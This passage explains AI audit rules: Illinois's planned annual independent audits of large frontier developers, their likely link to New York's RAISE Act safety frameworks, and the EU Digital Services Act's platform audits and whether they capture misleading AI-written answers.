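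Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in a US state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law resembles New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An Illinois audit will therefore probably check whether a developer follows its own framework, so it would cover misleading answers only as far as the framework does.

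The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules cover a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, a designated platform or search engine. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public health, and misleading content can contribute to both. But the auditor judges how the company handled those risks, so a company could receive a positive opinion even if no one has measured how often its AI-written answers mislead people.
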